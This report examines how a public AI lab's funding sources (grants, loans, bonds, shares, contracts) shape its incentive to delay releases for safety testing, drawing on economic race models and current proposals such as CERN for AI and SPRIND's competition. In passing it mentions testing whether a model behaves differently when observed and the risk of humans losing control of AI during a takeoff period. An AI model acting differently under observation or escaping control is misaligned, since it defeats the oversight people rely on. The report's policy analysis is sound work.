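# How the financing of a public AI lab shapes its safety incentives

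## Public AI labs and the pressure they are meant to escape

A public AI lab is an organisation that develops advanced AI models and is owned, mainly funded or controlled by one or more governments. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. In the last few years, academics, think tanks and some governments have argued for a public alternative. Much of their argument concerns independence from American and Chinese suppliers, but they usually make a safety argument too, that a company under pressure to make money may release a model before testing it properly, while a lab that doesn't have to make a profit could take its time.

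Whether a public lab could really escape that pressure depends on where its money comes from. A frontier lab, meaning one whose models rank with the most capable in the world, costs billions of euros a year. Most of the plans add loans, shares, licences, advance orders or sales to government grants, each with its own dates and conditions. No government has yet financed a frontier lab in these ways, so most of the evidence about how such money affects safety comes from other fields, such as infrastructure and vaccines.

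The closest current example of a public AI lab is EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, which seven European countries launched in Paris at the start of December 2026. The Élysée's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes a public-private initiative for research in "sovereign" AI. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), the lab will be a non-profit and will combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and says operations will start in the second quarter of 2027. If both figures describe the same funding, private partners supply most of the money, and EFAI is public only to the extent that governments control it.

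### What makes a lab public

Safety depends most on who decides whether to release a model now or delay it for more safety testing, so public money alone is not enough.

When a government subsidises a private company, the company's owners still make that decision. Silo AI, a Finnish developer, had the support of Finnish and EU supercomputers before the American chip maker AMD bought it. Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) cite the case in *Airbus for AI* as a warning about who ends up owning what the public helped to pay for. A newer example is the EU's publicly backed Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* reports that the European Commission chose a consortium led by Domyn, a private Italian technology company, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

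A public computing centre supplies machines for others to develop models on. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the EU is offering €10 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are large data centres of this type. Such a centre may ration time on its chips, but it has no model of its own to release or withhold.

Investors own a regulated private utility, but a public regulator limits what it may earn. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues explain that the regulator adds up the company's approved investments, such as poles and wires for a power company or computing clusters for an AI company, into a "regulated asset base". The company may recover the cost of these assets over their working life and earn an approved rate of return on the base. Because AI models age quickly, Tan and colleagues suggest recovery over two or three years. A €9 billion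 cluster with a three-year life would require collecting €3 billion a year from customers before any return, compared with €180 million a year for a dam that cost the same and lasted fifty years. The regulator can order safety audits, which they propose funding with a small levy on revenue, but managers who answer to private investors still decide when to release models. The appendix also covers state-owned utilities, which would be public labs, and franchises, in which a private operator runs state-owned assets for a fee. Whether a franchise counts as a public lab would depend on whether the contract leaves release decisions to the operator.

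"Public AI" is a broader term than "public AI lab". Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, use it for any government effort to develop AI hardware, computing power, models or applications, and they find four approaches among the governments they studied. Under outsourced provision, a government contracts with firms such as Amazon's cloud business or OpenAI. Under networked collaboration, it pays for work at universities and research institutes. Under state-corporate fusion, it works through state investment funds and state-owned enterprises, with China as a leading example. Under the fourth approach, public options, it creates and runs AI resources itself. A public option that trains its own advanced models is a public lab, and so is a state-owned company that does the same work if the state owns most of it or steers it. A government does not create a public lab by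 buying access to someone else's model.

### Commercial pressure

Commercial pressure is the push to release sooner or test less that comes from a developer's need for revenue, investment or market share. Suppose a company has finished training a model and its testers ask for two more months to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it seems to be under observation. For those two months the model earns nothing. Customers may sign with a rival, and investors who are weighing up the next funding round see last year's product. The company bears all of these costs itself and soon, while the harm from an under-tested model might never come and would fall largely on other people if it did. (Formal models of AI races start from much the same trade-off.)

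In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal predict that the profit motive will tend to lead companies towards "release without sufficient testing or controls". They infer this from the technology industry's habit of releasing products before thinking through the social consequences, and from its record on children's safety, privacy and election interference. For AI companies in particular, they cite low spending on safety research and the departures of two senior figures from OpenAI. Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic after reported disagreements over safety, and Ilya Sutskever went on to start a company named Safe Superintelligence.

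None of this measures testing time. A departure over safety is equally consistent with commercial pressure and with an honest disagreement about how dangerous the models are. It is perhaps more telling that both new companies then raised very large sums from private investors, according to press reports that Sitaraman and Pascal cite, so people who left with safety in mind took on the same kind of backers. OpenAI also looked for an alternative to private money. Tan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, telling an interviewer in 2021 that the company had sought public funding, but found no interest, before it adopted its "capped profit" form, which lets investors earn a return up to a limit. He thought that in a better-run country "this would be a public sector project".

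Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 bears more directly on release decisions. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's statement that it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Anthropic released the model anyway and, as a precaution, applied the stricter protections it had reserved for models above that threshold. This can be read as a commitment that held under commercial pressure, since the protections cost money and the company had no proof that it needed them. But the company did not hold the model back until the tests gave an answer, though the quoted statement does not show that revenue was the reason.

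AI companies' safety commitments are easy to change. In early 2025, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues wrote in *Building CERN for AI* that the most advanced risk frameworks were still voluntary and came from industry. A company that wrote its own rule can rewrite it when following it becomes expensive, and no outsider has standing to object. This is a reason to expect commitments to weaken under pressure, but it does not show that they have.

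The premise behind public labs is therefore plausible, but it rests more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Better evidence would be dated records of how long each company gave its testers, compared with the timing of its rivals' launches and its own funding rounds. Without such evidence, it is hard to say how much pressure a public lab would avoid, or how much pressure from its own lenders, shareholders or customers would cancel that advantage.

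### Grants, loans, bonds, shares and contracts

The table shows the basic forms of finance. Here, a model is "late" if the lab releases it after the planned date because testing continued.

| Form of money, and who pays | When the money arrives | On what condition | If the lab is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant: a government or public agency | Yearly or in stages | The lab does the agreed work; it repays nothing | No debt falls due, but the funder may cut or stop the next payment |
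| Loan: a bank, a public lender or a government | At the start or in stages | The lab repays the sum with interest on fixed dates and keeps its promises to the lender | Payments fall due all the same; missing one gives the lender legal rights against the lab |
| Bond: many investors, who can sell it on to others | At the start | The lab repays with interest on fixed dates, as with a loan | Payments fall due all the same, and new terms may need the consent of many holders |
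| Share: a state, a state fund or private investors | When the lab issues the shares | No repayment; the holder gets a part of any profit and usually a vote | Nothing falls due, but the shares may lose value and the holders may press or replace the managers |
| Contract: a customer, often a government body | Usually on delivery, sometimes partly before | The product meets the agreed terms | The lab waits for its money and may owe a penalty or lose the order |

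An appropriation is money that a legislature votes or member states pay in, and that the lab does not have to repay. It is the most common kind of grant for a public lab. Debt service is the interest and principal (the sum borrowed) that a borrower must pay on fixed dates. A lab that borrows €1 billion at 5 per cent and repays the principal in five equal yearly instalments owes €250 million at the end of the first year, €200 million of principal and €50 million of interest, whether or not it has released anything. A revenue bond is repaid only from the project's income, not from taxes. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract about how the borrower will behave, such as keeping a minimum amount of cash, and breaking it gives the lender rights even if the borrower has paid on time.

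State equity means shares that a government or a state-owned fund holds in the lab. An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not exist yet if it meets stated conditions. An advance market commitment (AMC) is the same promise made to any supplier that meets the specification. The acceptance test is the check a product must pass before the buyer has to pay. Procurement revenue is recurring income from selling existing products or services to government bodies.

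These forms of financing differ more in their timing than in who pays. A government can be a lab's grant-giver, lender, shareholder and customer at once, and it would view a six-month delay differently in each role.

### The main proposals and how each would pay

The sums are large because computing is expensive and its cost is rising. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run, the process that produces one model, will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They project that the cost of the leading computing cluster will rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years. Both projections multiply a 2025 estimate by a historical growth rate, 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 for clusters, and exclude salaries. The notes to the blueprint include a warning from Epoch AI, the research group behind the starting estimates, that the method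 has significant limitations. The projections are still a useful guide to the order of magnitude of a public lab's computing costs.

Sitaraman and Pascal propose the most complete protection from profit. The US federal government would build its own data centres, hire specialists and train models, alongside private companies that it would regulate somewhat like utilities. The lab would be publicly funded, owned and operated, which in practice means it would depend on appropriations. Researchers could work on poverty or disease without having to sell the results, and the government would save the profit margin that shareholders demand. Sitaraman and Pascal allow that the lab might serve only public uses, in which case it would need no outside customers. They give no total cost. The closest figure in their paper is a $455 million request for FASST, a US Department of Energy AI initiative, and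 they doubt that this would be enough even for FASST's aims.

Public funding that depends on a vote can also fall through. Tan and colleagues note that budget constraints and disputes among member states slowed Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, and that stop-start government funding contributed to the "AI winters". A lab funded by appropriations avoids pressure from customers and creditors, but it has to keep its political sponsors interested.

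In their blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several members of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership jointly supported by "bridge powers", states with real AI talent and infrastructure that cannot sustain a frontier programme alone. Members would contribute money, computing time, data or staff and receive access and licensing rights, possibly in proportion to their contributions. Licences here serve mainly to share out the benefits. A note to the text says the partnership would have no obligation to pursue short-term shareholder profit or market share, and could spend its resources on safe AI instead. But the group also describes reliable AI as an unmet market need, wants domestic firms to build on the models, and expects the partnership to reach the frontier and keep up with it. The partnership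 would therefore still face pressure to produce a competitive model, though not from shareholders.

*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the most detailed budget of the five proposals. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that the lab would need €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. They want core funding secured before work begins. It would come from the EU budget, national governments and private partners such as data-centre operators, or chip and drug companies with a use for secure computing. The rest of the income would vary. It would come from companies that fund particular programmes in return for a share of the intellectual property, from trusted companies that pay to license the models and run them for customers, and from renting out spare computing capacity.

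Petropoulos and colleagues call the variable income less predictable and advise the lab to budget conservatively for it. This is sound advice if testers are to decide when a model is released, because a lab that can cover its costs from core funding can afford to license a model late. They also propose a safety framework for releases, with deployment and security standards that tighten as models pass defined levels of capability. The member states' board would approve the framework, and an expert board and the director of security would ensure that staff follow it. Funding becomes harder after year three. The initial sum cannot sustain the lab indefinitely, and because AI chips last about four years on average, a large bill for replacements would arrive at about the time the first commitments run out. Petropoulos and colleagues ask for long-term pledges like those of the original CERN, whose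 members commit for at least seven years. If governments pledged less than that, licence fees and rent would have to grow to cover the shortfall.

Germany's programme is the only one of the five already spending money, and it directs labs towards the market rather than away from it. In July 2026 SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, chose ten teams from five European countries for a €125 million competition to build new frontier labs (SPRIND, 2026). Each team can receive up to €26.5 million without giving the agency any shares. Ten full awards would cost €265 million, so SPRIND can stay within its budget only because it drops teams after each round. On the programme's page, *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, SPRIND likens the scheme to a government-backed venture capital fund and promises that in autumn 2028 up to three winners will get backing to raise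 as much as €1 billion each. In its announcement, the agency says it wants companies that develop their own models and "run real products at scale".

By the definition above, the teams SPRIND funds are subsidised private companies. They do not have to repay their grants, but a team that spends a stage of the contest on extra testing may have less to show the jury at the next elimination. The winners will then need investors, most of whom will want a return.

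Tan, Jackson, Robin Berjon and the economist Diane Coyle propose a Public AI Company that would be shielded from commercial pressure but still have customers. Their model is Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European governments set up, partly with state loans, to compete with Boeing. National labs and companies from middle-sized powers would pool their work on training models and sell through a single service, and each national body would adapt the models for its own country. The proposal gives no overall budget, but it says a team of ten could deliver a basic first product in three months, using existing open models and about $150,000 of computing time, and that a $2 billion frontier model could come later.

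For the larger sums, Tan and colleagues list several of the instruments in the table. Governments could make advance market commitments, by which they mean incentives for public services to use the company's model. Governments could also take equity stakes and grant privileges, such as access to public data and computing, that let the company put public value ahead of short-term profitability. National bodies that chose to become utilities could add long-term loans and appropriations, and Tan and colleagues expect the regulated return to provide steady funding for safety research.

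In the same paper, Tan and colleagues argue that the company's long-term success must depend on whether its models can compete with ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek, and that its leaders should base commercial decisions on what customers need, without regard to political favour. They blame the failure of earlier public models on labs that had supercomputers but no product that anyone used, and they fear subsidies that keep a weak developer alive. They therefore ask for clear milestones, and for an orderly shutdown if the company does not scale or deliver. The company's privileges would relieve it of the need for quick profits, but the milestones would still give its managers a deadline for winning customers, and so a reason to hesitate if testers asked for two more months.

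## The argument that funding obligations bring the pressure back

The milestones that Tan and colleagues want for their Public AI Company are one case of a more general problem. Money that arrives only if a lab delivers may bring back the pressure that its founders kept out by avoiding private investors. The argument has four premises:

1. The obligation ties the lab's money to dates or to what its models can do.
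2. Safety work delays those dates or lowers those capabilities.
3. Whoever answers for the obligation also controls the release decision.
4. Nothing else offsets the push to release.

The argument needs all four, so a government that wants a cautious lab has to make only one of them false.

### The release decision

Let Δp be the amount by which extra testing before release lowers the probability of a serious accident, L the loss that the lab itself would bear in an accident, and C what waiting costs the lab. A lab that considers only its own finances tests for longer if

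Δp × L ≥ C

This base case uses invented figures. Six more months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4 to 1 per cent, so Δp is 0.03. An accident would cost the public €100 billion and the lab €5 billion. The testing is therefore worth 0.03 × €100 billion, or €3 billion, to the public. Six months without the model would cost the public €1 billion in delayed benefits, so the lab ought to wait. But the testing is worth only 0.03 × €5 billion, or €150 million, to the lab. If waiting would cost the lab more than that, it will release the model at once.

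If a grant covers the lab's running costs, the lab loses very little by waiting, so it tests the model before release. A lab that depends on sales could easily lose more than €150 million by waiting six months. In that case it would release the model, even though waiting would leave the public €2 billion better off.

C includes only the costs that the delay causes. If a loan payment is due in June, these include the income the lab would otherwise have earned by then and whatever the lender does if the lab cannot pay. The payment itself does not count, because the lab owes it whether or not it waits.

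Public ownership ought to raise L. Limited liability means a private company can rarely lose more than it owns, but a government has reason to care about the other €95 billion. If the lab's managers counted the whole public loss as their own, they would accept waiting costs of up to €3 billion. If they counted a fifth of it, they would accept up to €600 million, still four times the figure for a lab that counts only its own losses. A public lab with demanding funders might therefore test for longer than a private company, provided its managers count harm outside the lab.

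A grant can also make a lab too slow. Suppose a second six months of testing would cut the chance of an accident only from 1 to 0.8 per cent. The reduced risk would be worth €200 million to the public, but the delay in benefits would cost the public another €1 billion. A lab that loses nothing by waiting would still carry on testing.

### Whether the money has to depend on dates

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why a deadline might harm safety even if nobody wants it to. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding those parts draws effort away from the rest. For example, a factory that pays by the piece and cannot check quality may get more goods of worse quality.

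Holmstrom and Milgrom's formal example is a builder renovating a house. The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things the homeowner cannot measure, such as care over details. The homeowner pays a fixed fee plus a bonus for measured punctuality. If the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured things, the job is worthless, however punctual the builder is. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for the fixed fee alone and does not mind how it is divided. Without a bonus, the builder is therefore willing to divide the work as the homeowner wishes. With any bonus, the builder earns most by spending all of that time on punctuality, which makes the job worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, even for a builder who does not mind financial risk.

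Pay in ordinary companies fits this reasoning. In the fast-food chains that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants usually get no bonus on sales or profit. A large bonus would tempt those managers to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant they don't own.

Anyone can see whether an AI lab released a model in March, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly the lab tested it for dangerous behaviour. A payment that depends on a March release would therefore draw staff and computing time away from that testing. The deadline does less damage if the work that makes a model safe also makes it more useful.

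But Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof is also the best objection to the premise that the money will depend on dates, because it implies that a funder who values safety and cannot measure it should pay a fixed sum and leave out the deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. By the same logic, funders could safely set dates for an AI lab once they could specify and check its safety.

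The objection works only if the funder wants careful testing but cannot measure it. A homeowner cares how well a house is built because they have to live in it. A bondholder gets the same interest whether the lab's testers were thorough or careless, unless an accident ruins the lab. A government that lends to a lab or buys from it has reason to care about the testing as a homeowner cares about the house, but it may also have a budget office that wants to see deliveries.

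### Whether safety work costs time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that longer testing can reduce a developer's market share. But some safety work need not cause delay, because developers can test a model while they train it. Testing can also uncover faults that would have reduced sales later.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes this further. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that gives 50 per cent of its computing power to research on more capable models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The danger is that people lose control of AI during this period.

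If the lab diverts the extra computing power for safety research from customer services, every new capability still arrives on its original date. In Gan's main scenario, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Moving this computing power to safety research, with more of it moved early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent.

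A lab that had promised its funders a certain capability by a certain date could do this and still meet the date. It would be harder for a lab that repaid its funders out of sales, because the lab would be cutting services to the customers whose payments it relied on. Gan's result also concerns research during development. If testers find something worrying in a finished model just before launch, the lab still has to choose between launching on time and testing further.

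### Whether the same people must decide

A lab could also give the two responsibilities to different people. Its finance director would answer to the lenders, and a safety board with no financial targets would decide when to release a model. In theoretical work that supports this split, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the most easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, even if the two workers have identical abilities. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without distracting the second from tasks that nobody can measure. The expert board in the *CERN for AI* plan would partly separate the responsibilities in this way.

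Holmstrom and Milgrom's tasks, however, are separable, as when one teacher covers basic skills and another covers higher-level thinking, whereas a release is a single decision that affects both safety and money. Even if the members of a safety board have no targets of their own, they may know that the lab will run out of cash in March and that a delay until June could close it. Their salaries may also depend on income from the release. Separation would therefore work best in a lab with enough reserves or guaranteed funding to survive the board's longest likely delay.

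### The race for the prize

The release condition ignores the rivals a public lab would have. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much of the labs' speed comes from competition. In the model, three identical labs go through the takeoff period described above. Each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research, and finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H).

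Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a lab accepted it. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to the lab because it discounts later income, and another 2.5 per cent because its odds of the prize improve. But each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since its share of the total losses is a third. It therefore accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. In general, for N labs, this hurdle is

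N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. If a common rule set the same research share for all the labs so as to maximise their combined payoff, the hurdle would be only r, or 0.25 per cent. All the labs would slow down together, so none would lose its place in the contest.

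| Case in Gan's main scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing labs, unlike labs under a common rule, compete for the prize and ignore most of the danger they add. The share of the gap in risk that Gan attributes to competition depends on which of these two differences he removes first. Removing competition closes 91 per cent of the gap if he does it first and 39 per cent if he does it second, for an average of 65 per cent. That average assumes a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed. If the probability is 25 per cent, the average falls to 44 per cent.

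These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the model cannot show how fast real labs will go. It can show that, if the danger is as high as in the main scenario, impatience and disregard for others' losses would not be enough to make labs go as fast as the model's racing labs. Gan fixes each lab's safety effort at 5 per cent of its computing power, so no lab can gain time by cutting its tests. The results are about the speed of development and bear only indirectly on the release decision.

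Gan does not examine how labs raise their money, but his formula supports a rough inference. If capital costs more, a lab discounts later income more heavily, which raises r. Doubling r for all three labs, from about 3 to 6 per cent a year, would raise the hurdle from 8.25 to 9 per cent, of which the contest still makes up 7.5. By Gan's figures, the labs would then finish in roughly 15 or 16 months instead of 18, whereas removing the contest would add 37 months. In this model, then, a higher cost of capital speeds labs up much less than the contest for the prize does.

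The inference is weaker if AI is less dangerous than Gan's main scenario assumes. At a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe, the hurdle is only 1.7 per cent, and doubling r would raise it by almost as much as the contest does. If the probability is below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough to push the labs past 50 per cent research without any contest. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate at 5 to 10 per cent, though he argues that the probability during a fast takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. A discount rate also represents a loan poorly, because it adds a small penalty for every month of delay, whereas a missed payment can do a lab great harm in a single day.

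The size of the prize has a much larger effect. When Gan cuts the prize from a half to a quarter of the labs' total value, racing labs put only 8 per cent of their computing power into capability research and the probability of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. This suggests that funders would affect a public lab's speed more by how much of its future they make depend on beating its rivals than by the interest they charge.

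Even if a public lab held back, it would reduce the danger by less than a common rule could. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A public lab that entered as a fourth racer would increase the danger, as the table shows.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. If there are enough firms, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than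 good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that puts safety before speed can, in some circumstances, encourage private rivals to be more careful too, according to the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). That benefit depends on the project's caution, so funding obligations that made it hurry could make it just another competitor.

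A new public lab would probably also start behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a short, simplified race made players more likely to choose unsafe development. This finding came from exploratory analysis, and the experiment looked only at risks to the players themselves, so it is weak evidence about a lab that would endanger the public.

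### What might offset the push

Fear of a disaster may be enough to restrain labs. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose from moment to moment how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, constant racing is no longer in their interest, and they can keep to the pace of safety knowledge without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

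Fudenberg and Koh also find that heavier discounting tends to favour racing, and expensive capital would push a lab to discount more heavily. The effect disappears if the danger stays the same as the firms get further ahead of safety knowledge. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a time, because a firm that speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If one of them also counted the public's losses, as a public lab should, restraint would be easier to sustain.

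Liability and reputation can also offset the push because they raise L. In the base case, a lab that would lose €400 million by waiting would test only if an accident cost it at least €13.3 billion, so the penalties would have to be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well these work in the long run.

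Labs could also agree to test one another's models, or to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. US competition law may discourage this because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit output or share sensitive information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs even from legal agreements. He proposes legislation and official guidance to protect genuine safety work.

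The most prominent recent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

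According to Gan, each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour its developers did not intend. An internal team will check that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator will examine them from outside, and an independent committee of the company's board will oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models.

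For that reason, Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model. Each lab would gain as much from speed as before, so its hurdle for accepting a month's delay would stay at 8.3 per cent. The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster. When Gan raises every lab's safety effort from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, racing labs increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring it down to 4 per cent.

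Gan's model does not cover how well the auditors and committees would do their work. An independent committee could matter a good deal for a single release, but only if it could hold the release back when the company needed the money, and the accord leaves enforcement to the companies themselves.

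## Loans and bonds: who repays, and from what

In the base case, a grant-funded lab loses almost nothing by waiting, so it tests its model for another six months. A lab that has borrowed may lose a lot by waiting, but only if it has to repay the debt itself from income that starts with the release, and many public bodies borrow on terms that don't require this.

### Four ways to repay a debt

A government can issue bonds in its own name, pass the money to the lab and repay investors from taxes. Those investors look at the government's finances and have no reason to care when the lab releases anything. With a revenue bond, the lab or a company that owns its data centre borrows the money and would repay investors from licence fees, subscriptions and rent for spare computing time.

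A government can also lend money that the lab repays through a levy on each sale. If the product never sells, the lab owes nothing. Or several governments can promise yearly payments far into the future, and an intermediary can borrow against those promises so that the lab can spend the money now.

| Type of borrowing | Who repays | What a delay costs the lab | Who loses if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
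| Tax-backed bond | The government, from taxes | Nothing directly | Taxpayers |
| Revenue bond | The lab, from its own income | More interest, and default if it runs out of cash | The lab's owners first, then the bondholders |
| Sales-contingent loan | The lab, through a levy on sales | Nothing falls due before sales begin, though interest may build up | The lending government |
| Donor-repaid bond | Donor governments, from earlier pledges | Nothing directly | The donors |

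AI companies already use something close to a revenue bond. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes how Meta financed Hyperion, a data centre that will cost about $30 billion. Meta sold 80 per cent of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, about 90 per cent of the total. The venture will repay its lenders from Meta's rent. Meta commits to renting for only four years at a time, but if it leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta must make up the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating at the time of the paper and could not have supported such a loan alone. A new public lab would be in the same position unless a government backed it.

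At least one plan for a public lab, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, relies on this kind of money. Member states would control the lab, which would need at least $15 billion. Most of that would be project finance, which investors provide in return for a claim on one project's income. States and companies would support the financing by agreeing in advance to license or buy what the lab makes, and the lab would become financially independent within three to four years. If it borrowed the whole $15 billion at 5 per cent and repaid it in four equal yearly payments, it would owe about $4.2 billion a year.

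### What six months cost a borrower

Suppose the lab in the base case has borrowed €10 billion at 5 per cent and plans to repay it from the income that the new model brings in. If the release moves back six months, so does the repayment, and the lab pays interest for six months longer:

€10 billion × 0.05 × ½ = €250 million

The extra testing is worth only €150 million to the lab, so the lab skips it and releases the model. Once the debt passes €6 billion, the interest is enough reason to release, even without counting lost sales.

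If a loan contract fixes the repayment date, a lab without the cash must borrow elsewhere on worse terms or default. After a default, the lender may be able to demand the whole loan at once or seize the lab's data centre. A lab with plenty of cash can ignore the date, but one that needs money from a May release to make a June payment has a reason to release on time even if its testers find a safety problem in April.

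If a government repays the €10 billion, the lab doesn't pay the interest, so it tests. The government should want it to, because the reduction in risk is worth €3 billion, which is more than the €1 billion of delayed benefits even with the €250 million of interest added. A finance ministry that looks only at its own budget might still object to the €250 million.

The life of the asset matters as much as the interest rate. A borrower who repays a sum P in n equal yearly payments at interest rate r owes

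P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

a year. For €10 billion at 5 per cent, that is about €0.71 billion a year over 25 years, a normal term for a bridge or a power line, and €3.67 billion a year over three, which is nearer the useful life of a model and the chips that trained it. Delay also uses up more of a short life. If rivals will overtake the model three years from now whenever the lab releases it, a six-month delay takes away a sixth of its earning time. To collect the same total, the lab would have to earn about €4.4 billion a year instead of €3.67 billion. The owner of a 25-year asset would need only 2 per cent more a year.

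A lab can avoid much of this pressure by borrowing only for buildings and power supply, which last longer than chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment and the rest is for buildings and power supply. External lenders mostly finance the buildings and power, while the big technology companies tend to buy the chips with their own money. If the lab in the base case also borrowed only for buildings and power, it would borrow about €3.2 billion of its €10 billion and take the rest in grants. Six months' interest would be about €80 million, less than the testing is worth to the lab, so interest alone would no longer make it release early.

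### Owners with little of their own to lose

Debt also affects how much decision-makers would lose in an accident. The usual starting point is *Theory of the Firm* (1976), in which Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that owners protected by limited liability may gamble with their lenders' money, a problem economists call risk-shifting.

Suppose a lab owes €10 billion. A cautious plan will leave it worth €11 billion for certain. A bold plan will leave it worth either €16 billion or €4 billion, with equal chances, so €10 billion on average. The owners keep whatever remains after the debt. They get €1 billion under the cautious plan. Under the bold plan they get €6 billion half the time and nothing the other half, an average of €3 billion. They prefer the bold plan even though it leaves the lab worth less on average, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

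Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) applies similar reasoning to people outside the contract. It argues that a company takes too few precautions if it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. The base case already includes this effect, since the lab would bear only €5 billion of the cost of an accident.

Heavy borrowing further weakens the owners' incentive to test. Suppose lenders provided €10 billion of the lab's money and its owners only €1 billion, roughly the proportions at Hyperion. If an accident wipes out €5 billion, the owners lose their €1 billion and the lenders lose the other €4 billion. To the owners, the extra testing is now worth only 0.03 × €1 billion, or €30 million. Interest on a debt of just €1.2 billion would outweigh that.

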